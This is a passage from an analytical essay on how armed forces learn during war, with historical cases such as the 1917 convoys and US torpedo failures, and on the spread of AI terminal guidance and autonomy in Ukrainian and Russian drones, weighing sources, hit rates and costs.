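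The norm may also predate 1945. Goettlich, in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that European international law already limited conquest in the 19th century. The limits worked better in the colonised world than in Europe, where governments claimed land on the ground that its people belonged to their nation. But Europeans denied that most non-European peoples had any sovereignty to violate. A norm can thus restrain conquest between its members while leaving outsiders exposed to it, as Strang found and as happened in Karabakh.

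In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm*, Altman (2020) found that attempts to take whole states had become rare, but attempts to take parts of them had declined far less than earlier studies claimed. Attackers now tend to seize a small area, often with few inhabitants and no garrison, and then try to avoid a war over it. He concludes that fear of war restrains states more than respect for borders does. If he is right, the restraint would weaken when leaders came to think that a war would be short and easy, and confidence in military AI could lead them to think so, whether or not it was justified.

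Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much larger attempt than Altman's typical case. It failed to take Kyiv but left Russia holding a substantial part of the country. The subtitle of Fazal's March 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Conquest is Back", suggested that a peace deal in Ukraine could "further normalize what once was taboo". A deal that let Russia keep land would clearly breach the norm, but Ukraine would survive as a state. States also survive small seizures of the kind Altman describes. But such seizures favour whichever side reacts first, so a government that expected one might automate the defence of a remote border long before it had any reason to fear for its existence.

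## How armed forces learn during a war

Most states survive a defeat, and their armed forces can learn from it. This learning cycle has five steps, and a force can get stuck at any of them. Somebody notices a result, such as a jump in losses, and somebody proposes a cause. A unit then tries a change, and its commanders judge whether it helped. If they think it did, the force has to spread the change to everyone else through training and supply.

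American submariners in the Pacific struggled to find out why their torpedoes failed. From December 1941 captains reported that torpedoes missed easy targets or hit them without exploding. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. Correcting the depth exposed a fault in the magnetic exploder, and switching that off exposed another in the firing pin. The boats did not have a reliable torpedo until the autumn of 1943. Every patrol had brought back evidence, but the three faults produced much the same result. The bureau was best placed to find them but had a reason not to look, because it had designed the torpedo.

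A change can also stall after everyone agrees that it works. Johnson (2009), in *Darwinian Selection in Asymmetric Warfare*, cites a Pentagon study of US Marines who died of upper-body wounds. It found that 80% could have survived in newer armour that covered more of the body. Better armour had been available since 2003, but it took time to reach the field.

Software could greatly shorten this last step, since an army can update thousands of weapons in a day, while retraining thousands of gunners takes months. It would help less in settling disputes over why the weapons keep missing.

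### Convoys in 1917

Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare on 1 February 1917, sinking merchant ships without warning. In April the Allies lost 226 ships of more than 500 tons. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, knew of the losses but disagreed with its critics about the remedy. Its warships patrolled the approaches to Britain and hunted submarines while most merchant ships sailed alone. The alternative was the old practice of gathering merchant ships into convoys and surrounding them with warships.

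Senior officers objected that a convoy was a bigger target and harder to defend, and that its ships would be vulnerable while they assembled. They also thought they had too few escorts. According to *Convoys in World War I*, the Admiralty believed that 2,400 ships a week would need protection, because it relied on customs statistics that counted every arrival and departure, including those of small coastal vessels that might call at several ports in a week. The Ministry of Shipping's records showed about 140 ocean-going ships a week.

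The totals are approximate. The same account converts 2,400 ships a week into 300 a day, when the correct figure is about 340, and other histories give 2,500 arrivals and as many departures. These discrepancies matter little because the error was so large. The *British Admiralty Memorandum Concerning Convoys from New York and Ports Northward*, a staff plan of May 1917, proposed that six destroyers meet each Atlantic convoy and bring it into port. Suppose a convoy has 20 ships and six destroyers can bring in one convoy a week. The navy would then need 42 destroyers for 140 ships a week, but 720 for 2,400, far more than it owned. The Naval Staff's history of the campaign lists 48 destroyers available for patrol and escort off Ireland at the end of July, so with the correct number of ships, a scheme that had looked impossible was just about feasible.

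It is harder to say how much of the delay the wrong number caused. Many of those 48 destroyers were American, and the United States had entered the war only on 6 April, so the shortage of escorts earlier in the year was partly real. Commander Reginald Henderson, a fairly junior officer at the Admiralty, worked with the Ministry of Shipping to correct the count. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, describes him and other officers passing information to the War Cabinet outside official channels, at some risk to their careers. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, later took credit for forcing the navy to adopt convoys during his visit to the Admiralty on 30 April, but the navy's senior admiral, John Jellicoe, had approved them three days earlier.

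In a telegram of 1 May, published by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, the Admiralty said it had adopted convoys "in principle" and asked the Americans to help escort the ships from New York. It already had some evidence that convoys worked. Since February the Royal Navy had escorted coal ships across the Channel to France and lost very few, though sceptics could reply that the crossing was short. An experimental convoy from Gibraltar arrived in May without loss, and regular Atlantic convoys began in June.

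After that, the use of convoys spread quickly. In a letter of 13 August, Vice Admiral William S. Sims, who commanded US naval forces in European waters, described convoys from New York, Virginia and Nova Scotia, and others that gathered ships in the South American trade on the African coast. On 11 September he reported nine regular convoys arriving in British waters every eight days. Counting from the start of the unrestricted campaign, the navy took about three months to decide to use convoys and a little over four more to make them routine. A harsher assessment would count from 1915, because German submarines had been attacking merchant ships since early in the war.

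Allied losses fell from 226 ships in April to 87 in September. Convoys don't explain the whole drop, because the navy was improving its other methods too. Weapons and Warfare reports, for example, that the British used twice as many depth charges a month in 1917 as in 1916.

It is better to compare ships that sailed in convoy with ships that sailed alone during the same campaign. In the waters around Britain, submarines sank 257 of the 83,958 ships that sailed under escort, or about three in every thousand. They also sank 1,500 ships that sailed alone. Calculating a loss rate for that group requires a count of all the ships that sailed alone, but *Convoys in World War I* puts the loss rate in convoy at a tenth of the rate for independent ships. The two groups differed in speed and route, though probably not by enough to explain a tenfold gap.

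Convoys worked mainly because grouping ships made them harder to find in a large sea. A lookout on a submarine can see 20 ships together from only slightly farther away than a single ship, so gathering them leaves most of the ocean empty. Most submarines then find nothing, and one that does find a convoy has little time to fire before the escorts reach it. Critics of convoys within the Admiralty had considered what would happen after a submarine found a convoy, but had neglected how rarely submarines would find one.

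The Germans responded by attacking outward-bound ships, which still sailed alone. In August the Admiralty told Vice Admiral Sir Lewis Bayly, Commander, Southern Ireland, that it intended to convoy those as well. It planned to have the same destroyers escort an outward-bound convoy, leave it at dusk, and meet a homeward-bound one the next day. German submarines then moved closer to the coast. In October two German cruisers attacked a convoy off Shetland whose escort was strong enough only to fight submarines, and sank nine merchant ships and both destroyers. In December German destroyers wiped out another convoy on the same route, and the British then sent much heavier warships to cover the route.

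Convoys also took the choice of course and speed away from merchant captains, who now had to follow a route that naval staff had picked. Many captains had doubted that they could keep station in a crowd of ships at night. They gave up control to other people rather than to machines, but losses at sea led them to do so within months.

### What war does to the conditions for learning

Sharman, cited earlier on the low death rate of states, lists five conditions for learning: frequent feedback, slow change in the environment, clear causes, strong incentives and easy implementation. He judges states by how they do in wars between great powers. Those wars are rare, so each state gets only a few lessons, and by the next war its weapons and enemies have changed. If a whole war counts as one lesson, it is hard to see how any general staff could learn much.

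Once fighting starts, feedback becomes far more frequent. Before 1914, the Royal Navy had not fought a major fleet battle against another great power for about a century, but in 1917 the Admiralty received reports of new shipping losses every day. Most of this frequent feedback comes from small events. An army that fires thousands of shots can find out within weeks whether software hits more targets than its gunners do. But it opens a new front only once or twice in a war, so it may never learn whether a machine would have chosen a better time.

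Combat can also reveal a cause of failure that peacetime exercises hide. Between the world wars, both Britain and Germany invented new forms of armoured warfare. According to Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, British planners built armoured brigades almost entirely out of tanks and expected them to fight with very little help from infantry or artillery, while the Germans combined all three. When the two met in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942, the British did badly and had to return to methods they had discarded. Years of manoeuvres had not persuaded them that their design was wrong. Kuo warns that learning is difficult even in wartime, partly because the enemy hides its losses and lies about what hurt it.

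The environment stops being stable, which is the biggest change for the worse. When a method works, the enemy has a reason to counter it, so it may be useless two months later. An American air force officer in Afghanistan told Johnson that insurgents needed only 14 days to adjust to a new American tactic and attack in a new way. This is one officer's estimate for one kind of warfare, but the convoy case follows the same pattern over months.

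War strengthens incentives, but not always in ways that help armed forces learn. Gunners want to survive and governments want to win, but a colonel who reports that his tactics have failed may lose his command. The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance defended its faulty torpedo while American crews were going to sea with it.

War makes new equipment easier to introduce, because parliaments approve money without much argument and equipment wears out so fast that the army has to replace it anyway. But retraining becomes harder, because a division in contact with the enemy can't spend two months on it. In Iraq, American troops bolted improvised metal plates onto their vehicles, which required only a workshop. The army later brought in new vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflected blasts from below, but these required a design, a contract and factories.

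So war makes it easier for a force to learn about methods that it uses often and whose results it can measure quickly. Many of the decisions that armies are most tempted to delegate to AI, such as steering a weapon onto its target, are of this kind. Sharman's pessimism about learning is much more convincing for a choice that comes once in a war.

### Selection below the level of the state

Sharman also argues that learning depends on a real threat of elimination. Firms have to improve because they may go bankrupt, and a state that is almost certain to survive lacks that pressure. But even when a state is quite safe, its army may lose whole units, dismiss commanders and scrap a failed weapon design in a single month of heavy fighting. These removals change the force much as bankruptcies change an industry, and they happen far more often than states are eliminated. In the Price equation, they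 count as change within survivors, because the state itself survives.

The American submarine force adapted during the Second World War largely by replacing its captains. Before the war it had trained them to attack warships by stealth, and many proved too cautious for a campaign against merchant shipping. Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991), a study of how armed forces innovate, explains that submarines operated so independently that headquarters could do little by issuing new instructions. Younger captains accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. The force made this change even though the United States was never likely to lose its independence during the campaign.

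Weapon designs go through the same process. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, insurgents set off bombs with garage-door remotes. CIA agents drove around transmitting garage-door signals, which blew up any bomb-makers nearby. The trick soon became less effective because other bomb-makers came up with better detonators. *Darwin explains the futility of killing insurgents*, by Fabius Maximus, recounts this from a report in *The Economist*.

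In Johnson's general theory, soldiers, tactics, weapons and leaders vary, and combat removes the less effective ones more often, unless it kills at random, as indiscriminate bombardment does. This alone only leaves a smaller army of better soldiers. The force improves over time when new recruits copy the survivors. Johnson predicts three measurable results: numbers fall until recruits arrive, variety falls because the extremes disappear, and the average shifts towards whatever survived.

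Johnson uses the theory to explain why insurgents seem to learn faster than powerful armies. Insurgents come from many backgrounds and improvise, while American soldiers carry similar weapons and follow a common doctrine that an enemy can study. Insurgents also die in much larger numbers, so combat weeds out more of the less capable fighters. Johnson borrows a biologists' saying here, that the fox is running for its dinner but the rabbit is running for its life. Insurgents also stay in the same district for years, while American units go home after a tour and take their local knowledge with them.

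His evidence gives the theory only limited support. He shows that the number of enemy soldiers killed for each American killed in Vietnam followed no clear trend between 1966 and 1968, although the United States sent far more troops, and that a similar ratio in Iraq did not improve from 2003 to 2006. The ratio would stay flat if both sides learned equally fast, but also if neither side learned anything. Heavy losses can also destroy knowledge, because a group that loses its best bomb-maker before he has trained anyone has to start again from nothing.

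In a 2008 presentation quoted by Fabius Maximus, the counterinsurgency specialist David Kilcullen suggested that government forces mainly adapt while insurgents mainly evolve. A commander adapts when he reads a report and rewrites a procedure. A network of bomb-makers can evolve without any member understanding why its bombs have improved, because its careless members have died. An army could come to delegate to AI in either way. Its staff might compare hit rates and order the change, or crews who left their weapons on automatic might survive more often and teach their replacements to do the same.

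Johnson expects selection to roughly cancel out between large armies of similar type, such as the German and Soviet armies in the Second World War. For AI, this implies that two great powers that had to keep up with each other could both finish a long war with machines making far more of their decisions, without either having gained an advantage from it.

The American record in Iraq fits poorly with Sharman's claim. Nobody thought the insurgency could destroy the United States, yet the American army changed its vehicles and much of its approach, though slowly. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, points out that few American officers died in the wars after 2001, so these wars did not bring the rapid turnover that usually helps new methods spread. Sharman may therefore be right that danger to the state speeds up learning, even though armed forces can learn without it.

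### Why the larger changes come late

Rosen doubts wartime learning for a different reason, arguing that it often arrives after the war is largely decided. He distinguishes reform, which helps a force do an accepted job better, from innovation, which changes how one of its main branches fights or creates a new branch. Officers can carry out reforms using their existing measures of success, but to innovate they must first work out a new definition of success, then collect information about it, and then build the new capability in quantity while it can still affect the war.

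His example from 1914–18 is the British tank. The army had the invention but lacked a way to value it, since its commanders came only slowly to see the war as a contest of attrition, and their estimates of German casualties were poor. The tank's worth became clear once they measured success by how economically they used men, and the Battle of Cambrai supplied a striking comparison in November 1917, a year before the war ended. American bomber commanders had a similar problem in the Second World War. They could see whether they had hit a factory, but their analysts overrated the importance of ball bearings and were slow to recognize the importance of oil.

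A force can do well by the wrong measure of success. Rosen retells an exchange in which an American officer insisted that the United States had never suffered a tactical defeat in Vietnam, and a North Vietnamese officer replied that this was true but irrelevant. An army could make the same mistake much faster if it judged its targeting software by the number of targets destroyed.

In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko argues that the limits Rosen described were those of slow, industrial-era armed forces and no longer apply. Ukraine made its drone units a separate branch in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. This wartime change meets Rosen's definition of an innovation. Two years somewhat understates the time it took, because Ukraine had been fighting Russia and its proxies since 2014.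 Rosen was also mainly concerned with whether an innovation comes soon enough to decide the war, which the creation of a branch does not show. Still, Zhuiko makes a good case that cheap commercial parts and constant testing at the front shorten the time it takes to turn an idea into a new organisation.

Rosen's distinction between reform and innovation helps to separate lesser degrees of delegation from greater ones. Adding terminal guidance to a drone that a pilot already flies is a reform, because the pilot's job stays the same and everyone agrees on what counts as a hit. Building a force in which machines choose the targets and officers give only general instructions would be an innovation, because it would require new careers, new training and a new idea of the officer's role. If Rosen is right, armed forces at war will add the guidance quickly but reorganise late or not at all.

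Armies in the same war can also learn at very different speeds. In *Dying to Learn* (2021), Michael Hunzeker compares the British, French and German armies on the Western Front between 1914 and 1918. All three faced the same deadlock and pursued much the same solutions: new assault tactics, closer cooperation between infantry and artillery, and a flexible defence in depth. He judges that only the German army had put all of them into practice by the end of the war. He attributes the difference to how much authority commanders at the front had, how firmly headquarters controlled training, and whether an independent body assessed new doctrine.

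These features match the steps of the learning cycle, since commanders with some freedom try more things, independent assessors pick out what worked, and central training spreads it. In 1915 the Germans set up an assault battalion under Captain Willy Rohr to test new tactics and then teach them to other units. Germany still lost the war, against a coalition with more men and material, and many historians rate the British army of late 1918 more highly than Hunzeker's ranking suggests. His account also raises a problem for an army that delegates heavily to AI. If the same software makes the choices in every unit, training becomes almost instant, but junior officers no longer try different things, and headquarters has fewer results to compare.

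Some forces fail to learn at all. Removing people and designs improves a force only if those in charge remove the right ones. General Luigi Cadorna, who commanded the Italian army from 1915 to 1917, launched eleven offensives along the Isonzo river with broadly similar methods and enormous losses. He dismissed more than 200 generals, but this did little good because he tended to punish officers who lacked aggression or questioned his orders, and these may well have included the ones who understood the problem. Governments can also, for political reasons, prevent soldiers from doing what they know would work.

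### How many rounds a war allows

A rough calculation shows that an army with a shorter learning cycle can improve much more during a war. Suppose that an army begins a three-year war with a gap of 100 between its methods and the best ones available, and that each cycle closes 10% of the remaining gap. With a two-month cycle, it completes 18 cycles and reduces the gap to 100 × 0.9¹⁸, or about 15. With a six-month cycle, it completes only six, and the gap is still about 53. The starting figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

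The calculation so far has the enemy standing still. Suppose instead that the enemy's own changes reopen the gap by 2.5 points a month. Each round then leaves the army with

new gap = 0.9 × old gap + 2.5 × months in the cycle

| Time for one cycle | Rounds in three years | Gap left if the enemy stands still | Gap left if the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 78 | Under 1 | 12 |
| Two months | 18 | 15 | 58 |
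| Six months | 6 | 53 | 123 |
| One year | 3 | 73 | 154 |

Against an enemy that adapts, the army with a six-month cycle learns something in every round but still ends the war further behind than it began. With a four-month cycle, it closes ten points of the gap in each round and the enemy reopens ten, so the gap stays at 100 for the whole war even though both sides keep changing.

The best available method does not always delegate the most decisions to machines. If an army enters a war with software that fires on friendly aircraft, adopting the best method may mean returning some of those decisions to people.

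## Drones and autonomy in the Russia–Ukraine war

Russia's war against Ukraine is the most direct recent test of whether fighting leads armies to delegate decisions to machines. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, both armies have had time to learn and adapt many times. Both states have survived, so the elimination of states cannot explain any change in how they fight. The open questions are which decisions the armies have delegated and whether they did so because of results in battle.

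### From radio to cable and software

Early in the war, people flew almost all small drones by radio. Ukrainian units used Chinese consumer quadcopters to look for targets, and increasingly attacked with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video and usually crashes into the target. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By September 2026, drones accounted for over 95% of strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister who has promoted drones for years (cited in Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones that a person steers all the way to the target, so it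 measures drone use rather than autonomy.

These drones fail when the enemy jams their control signal. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of 200 or 300 metres, and use larger transmitters to disrupt much wider areas. A drone can therefore fly several kilometres and lose contact with its pilot just before it hits. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends.

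The quickest remedy for jamming was to change frequency, which worked until the enemy's jammers covered the new one. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine fixed-frequency drones, which performed badly in 2022. Its staff told CSIS that they visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a jam-resistant model.

Some drones replace the radio link with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds as they fly. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. Russian units used these drones heavily in the Kursk region from the second half of 2024, and Ukrainian units adopted them too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, judges that cable has severely limited the effect of jamming on drones.

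Terminal guidance makes a drone less dependent on its radio link. The pilot locks on to a target from outside the jammer's range, and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Ukraine began buying such drones in 2024. In September 2025, two Ukrainian companies, Vyriy and The Fourth Law, announced mass production of an FPV drone with terminal guidance as standard, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of terminal guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range fixed-wing drones.

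Russia has worked on autonomous drones as well as cable-guided ones. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes how Serhiy Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's defence forces, showed reporters a newly intercepted Russian drone in autumn 2025 that could find and attack targets by itself. In October 2026 Russian forces began to use another drone with AI functions, the Koshchei, according to Ukrainian accounts relayed by Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Most of what outsiders know about Russian autonomy comes from Ukrainians who have examined wreckage, and they learn more about what a drone can do than about how Russian crews use it.

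### What the software decides

Both armies have handed steering on the final approach to software more clearly than any other decision. With VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on. Software then flies the final dive. RBC-Ukraine reports that a module made by The Fourth Law takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in less than 20 seconds.

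A VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections to the drone's course during the dive as long as the radio link survives. If the link fails, nobody can call off the strike, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target the pilot chose. An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, so this is a smaller change from earlier practice than it sounds.

Software also helps recognise targets. On the Kolibri 10, a Ukrainian FPV drone, it draws a rectangle around each possible target, including some the pilot might miss, and starts homing only after the operator confirms the attack, according to the manufacturer (UA.News, *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*). Far from the front, AI searches more than 50,000 video streams a month for targets, Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC. People may still choose what to attack, but they increasingly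 choose from targets that software has identified.

Officially, humans still choose targets and authorise strikes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence maintains in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that a person still decides whether to strike. Independent assessments mostly agreed. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russian and Ukrainian AI-enabled drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI as mainly "human-in-the-loop".

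When a drone searches an area after losing contact, it is harder to tell whether the operator or the machine chose the target. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target on its own. The same article includes a comment that AI cannot yet decide which vehicle to hunt and only heads for the object that best matches a stored image. But if three trucks are on the road, the drone selects one of them by heading for the best match, even though a person chose the kind of target and the area.

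Beskrestnov's captured drone was at least as autonomous. It neither sent nor received signals, so no operator could have confirmed its target after launch. One drone doesn't show how common this is, but in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer who makes drones for Ukraine's National Guard says both sides have the capability but do not use it widely.

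Ukraine has taken automation furthest in weapons whose targets carry no people. In 2026 Fedorov, then still minister, announced that an interceptor drone had shot down a Shahed, a long-range attack drone, after a single click from its operator. He said 95% of the engagement was automated, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. That figure depends on how the engagement is divided into steps, and if the click is the permission to fire, the remaining 5% includes the most important step.

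Wartime learning can delay delegation to AI as well as spread it. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically. Its representative told the BBC that the guns have no automatic firing option because of the risk of friendly fire, since Russian and Ukrainian soldiers may wear the same uniform and AI may not tell them apart. He said DevDroid could enable automatic firing but wants more experience first.

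Software flies drones much of the way to targets deep inside Russia by comparing the ground below with stored maps, whereas the pilot of a short-range FPV drone flies the route and lets software finish the attack. According to CSIS, in early 2025 a person still controlled most of the Lyutyi's final approach. That long-range drone reportedly carried out up to 80% of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. In September 2026, a Russian security source told the state news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes, but that people still control some of those aimed at high-value targets. Sources on opposite sides of the war thus suggest that people keep control when it matters exactly what the drone hits.

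### How many drones, and who counted them

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, which Breaking Defense (2025) put at about a million. This was an outside estimate, because Ukraine had published no target. In August 2026 the journalist Андрійко reported in *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* that the ministry now wants machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

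Ukraine's use of AI guidance is harder to measure than its ambitions for it. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It didn't give the number of strikes or their share of the total, and it has an interest in showing that its programme works. Better record-keeping might also account for much of the increase. Ukrainian units log their results in a system called Mission Control, and UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) reports that monthly entries rose from about 196,000 to more than 1.8 million over the same period. If the ministry counted strikes from this system, successful AI-guided strikes per logged mission rose by only about 9%.

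The most specific figure for 2026 is for the Hornet, an American-made weapon that can fly more than 200 km. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) does not name the source, so readers cannot judge the source's interest. The figures also do not show whether a person approved each target.

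Ten thousand Hornets in three months is about 110 a day. Ukraine's armed forces were recording more than 6,600 targets hit each day in July, so even if every Hornet hit a target, Hornets would account for less than 2% of the total. But their targets may be worth far more than a trench or a van near the front. For 2026, Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 9 million drones, according to Kryzhanivska. None of these figures gives the proportion of Ukrainian drones that carry guidance, and the figure of half is still only a hope expressed in 2025, not a measurement.

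There is physical evidence for Russia but no comparable count of use. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* identified 705 AI-relevant components in Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. American companies supplied more than half and Chinese companies less than 9%. Russia is evidently fitting its drones with hardware that could support autonomy, but a processor that can be used to recognise tanks can also be used only to process video for a pilot.

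### How often guided drones hit

According to the best-known comparison, by CSIS, drones hit their targets 10–20% of the time without autonomous navigation and 70–80% of the time with it. CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who profit if armies believe the higher figure. Nobody had assigned guided and unguided drones to similar crews and targets, so better crews or easier targets may explain some of the gap. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots typically hit 30–50% of the time even without guidance. For guided drones, a "hit" also includes landing within a reasonable distance of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

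Other claims also come from the makers. The Fourth Law's chief executive says its module made strikes two to four times as effective, a smaller improvement than the jump from 10–20% to 70–80% would usually imply. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper *Le Monde*, reports that the module's first ten test launches all hit. That is encouraging, but a module with an 85% hit rate would hit ten times in a row about one time in five.

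The Ukrainian ministry's trial in September 2026 was fairer, since seven manufacturers faced the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 km, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. A team passed if it hit on two of three attempts, and six of the seven passed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

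P(pass) = 3p² − 2p³

At a hit rate of 75%, a team would have an 84% chance of passing, so about six of seven teams should pass. If the hit rate were 20%, the chance would be about 10%, and six passes would be extremely unlikely. The trial therefore supports the higher range, at least on a test ground. The pilots were not under fire, and the ministry's account doesn't mention jamming.

An army can find guidance worth buying without believing the makers' best figures. A typical radio-controlled FPV drone costs as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent, and CSIS puts The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100. Dividing a drone's price by its hit rate gives the cost of one hit. The table uses $100 for the module and the midpoint of each hit-rate range.

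| How the drone reaches the target | Price | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, by hand | $350 | 15% | $2,330 |
| Highly skilled pilot, by hand | $350 | 40% | $875 |
| Guidance, at the reported rate | $450 | 75% | $600 |
| Guidance, at half the reported rate | $450 | 37.5% | $1,200 |

The module pays for itself once it raises an ordinary pilot's hit rate from 15% to a little over 19%. An army with few expert pilots would therefore want it even if its makers greatly exaggerated the hit rate. An army with mostly expert pilots would gain much less, and would lose money if the true hit rate were only half the reported one.

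### How fast each army changes

How quickly an army can adapt in this war depends heavily on what it has to change. Software can change quickly. One example in CSIS's study is Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software, and then updates every station remotely. Hardware takes longer. Fitting a recognition kit from the company ZIR to a new drone model takes several weeks to a month. Soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

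Terminal guidance as a whole took much longer than three weeks to spread. Russian jamming was already defeating drones in 2022, but Ukraine placed its first substantial order for guided drones in 2024, and large-scale use began in 2025. This learning cycle therefore took about three years. Companies could update software quickly, but they first had to make it work on a cheap chip, and the army had to test, approve and pay for it.

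Estimates for Russia are vaguer, and neither of the two accounts here gives the length of a cycle in days or months. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* infers a slower innovation cycle from captured hardware and intercepted communications, but adds that Russia deploys a design in volume once it is proven. The Ukrainian military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko told UNN that Russia may be one or two steps behind in certain areas. He also thought that Ukraine was technologically ahead but often responded late to new threats, such as Russia's jet-powered drones.

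Russian forces have made some changes quickly. The Institute for the Study of War cites Russian and Ukrainian reports from late September 2025 that Russian units had begun using cheap fixed-wing drones to carry smaller ones, which extended their reach beyond 25 km on several parts of the front. But Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, observed in January 2026 that apart from drone attacks, Russian forces still struggled with complicated joint manoeuvres. In RUSI's *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026), he blames soldiers' lack of training. This fits Rosen's expectation that armies at war improve an accepted task sooner than they reorganise themselves.

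How long an advantage lasts depends on how quickly the enemy can copy it. CSIS found that either side could copy a hardware design within weeks, but that encryption made software much harder to copy. Even when both armies adopt the same hardware, they may use it differently. Wiggins (2026) describes how Russian technicians packed the hollow core of the fibre-optic spool with explosives, while Ukrainian engineers put electronics there. Because software is harder to copy, armies have another reason to work on guidance rather than on cable, which anyone with money can buy.

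### Cable, labour and cheap chips

The most serious objection to the idea that jamming forces armies to delegate is that fibre-optic cable also overcomes jamming, and it leaves the pilot in control until impact. Cable-controlled drones make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had taken the simpler approach of scaling up cable, which turned out to be far more effective than AI. Goncharuk also runs a technology company and has no obvious reason to favour cable. A drone operator in the same article called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly, although six manufacturers had passed a test of AI targeting against moving vehicles by September 2026.

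The Atlantic Council lists countermeasures against cable-guided drones, ranging from physical barriers and shotguns to acoustic sensors. Cable supply is a larger problem. The price of a 50-kilometre spool rose from about $300 to about $2,500, Kyiv Independent reports, and both armies import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. At the higher price, a spool costs 25 times as much as a $100 guidance module, though many missions need a much shorter one. The same article describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia, which suggests that the National Guard is unusual among Ukrainian forces. The price of Chinese cable may therefore partly determine how much control pilots keep.

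Range offers a rough test of whether armies delegate to AI because they have no other answer to jamming. If so, they should delegate most where cable cannot reach. The Hornet fits this prediction, since no cable would stretch 200 km and most of its strikes used AI. The timing fits less well, because Ukraine put AI guidance on short-range drones a year earlier than on medium-range ones. Cable seems to have reduced, but not removed, the need to delegate at short range.

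A satellite link could keep a person in control over longer distances, but an army that rents the link depends on its supplier. Kryzhanivska reports that in November 2026, speed restrictions on Starshield, a satellite service from the American company SpaceX, spread to all Ukrainian-held territory and areas along the front. After three days, all missions using the service had reportedly failed. This dependence gives Ukraine a reason to pursue autonomy even if Russia never improves its jammers.

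A shortage of soldiers is another explanation for delegation. Officers and industry officials told CSIS that Ukraine's central aim was to take its soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more of them. Terminal guidance only partly helps with this, because it lets a novice fly a drone usefully but each drone still needs a pilot. The shortage better explains delegation away from the front, in work that an army would want to automate even without jamming. For example, a Ukrainian system called Griselda transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian conversations, and its founder claims that it cuts the human labour involved by 99%.

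A ground robot that navigates autonomously spares soldiers a dangerous trip and keeps moving when the radio fails. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (December 2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer Tencore had tested autonomous navigation on a robot during a combat mission. The headline's claim that this was a world first deserves some caution, since the brigade and Tencore both benefit from it.

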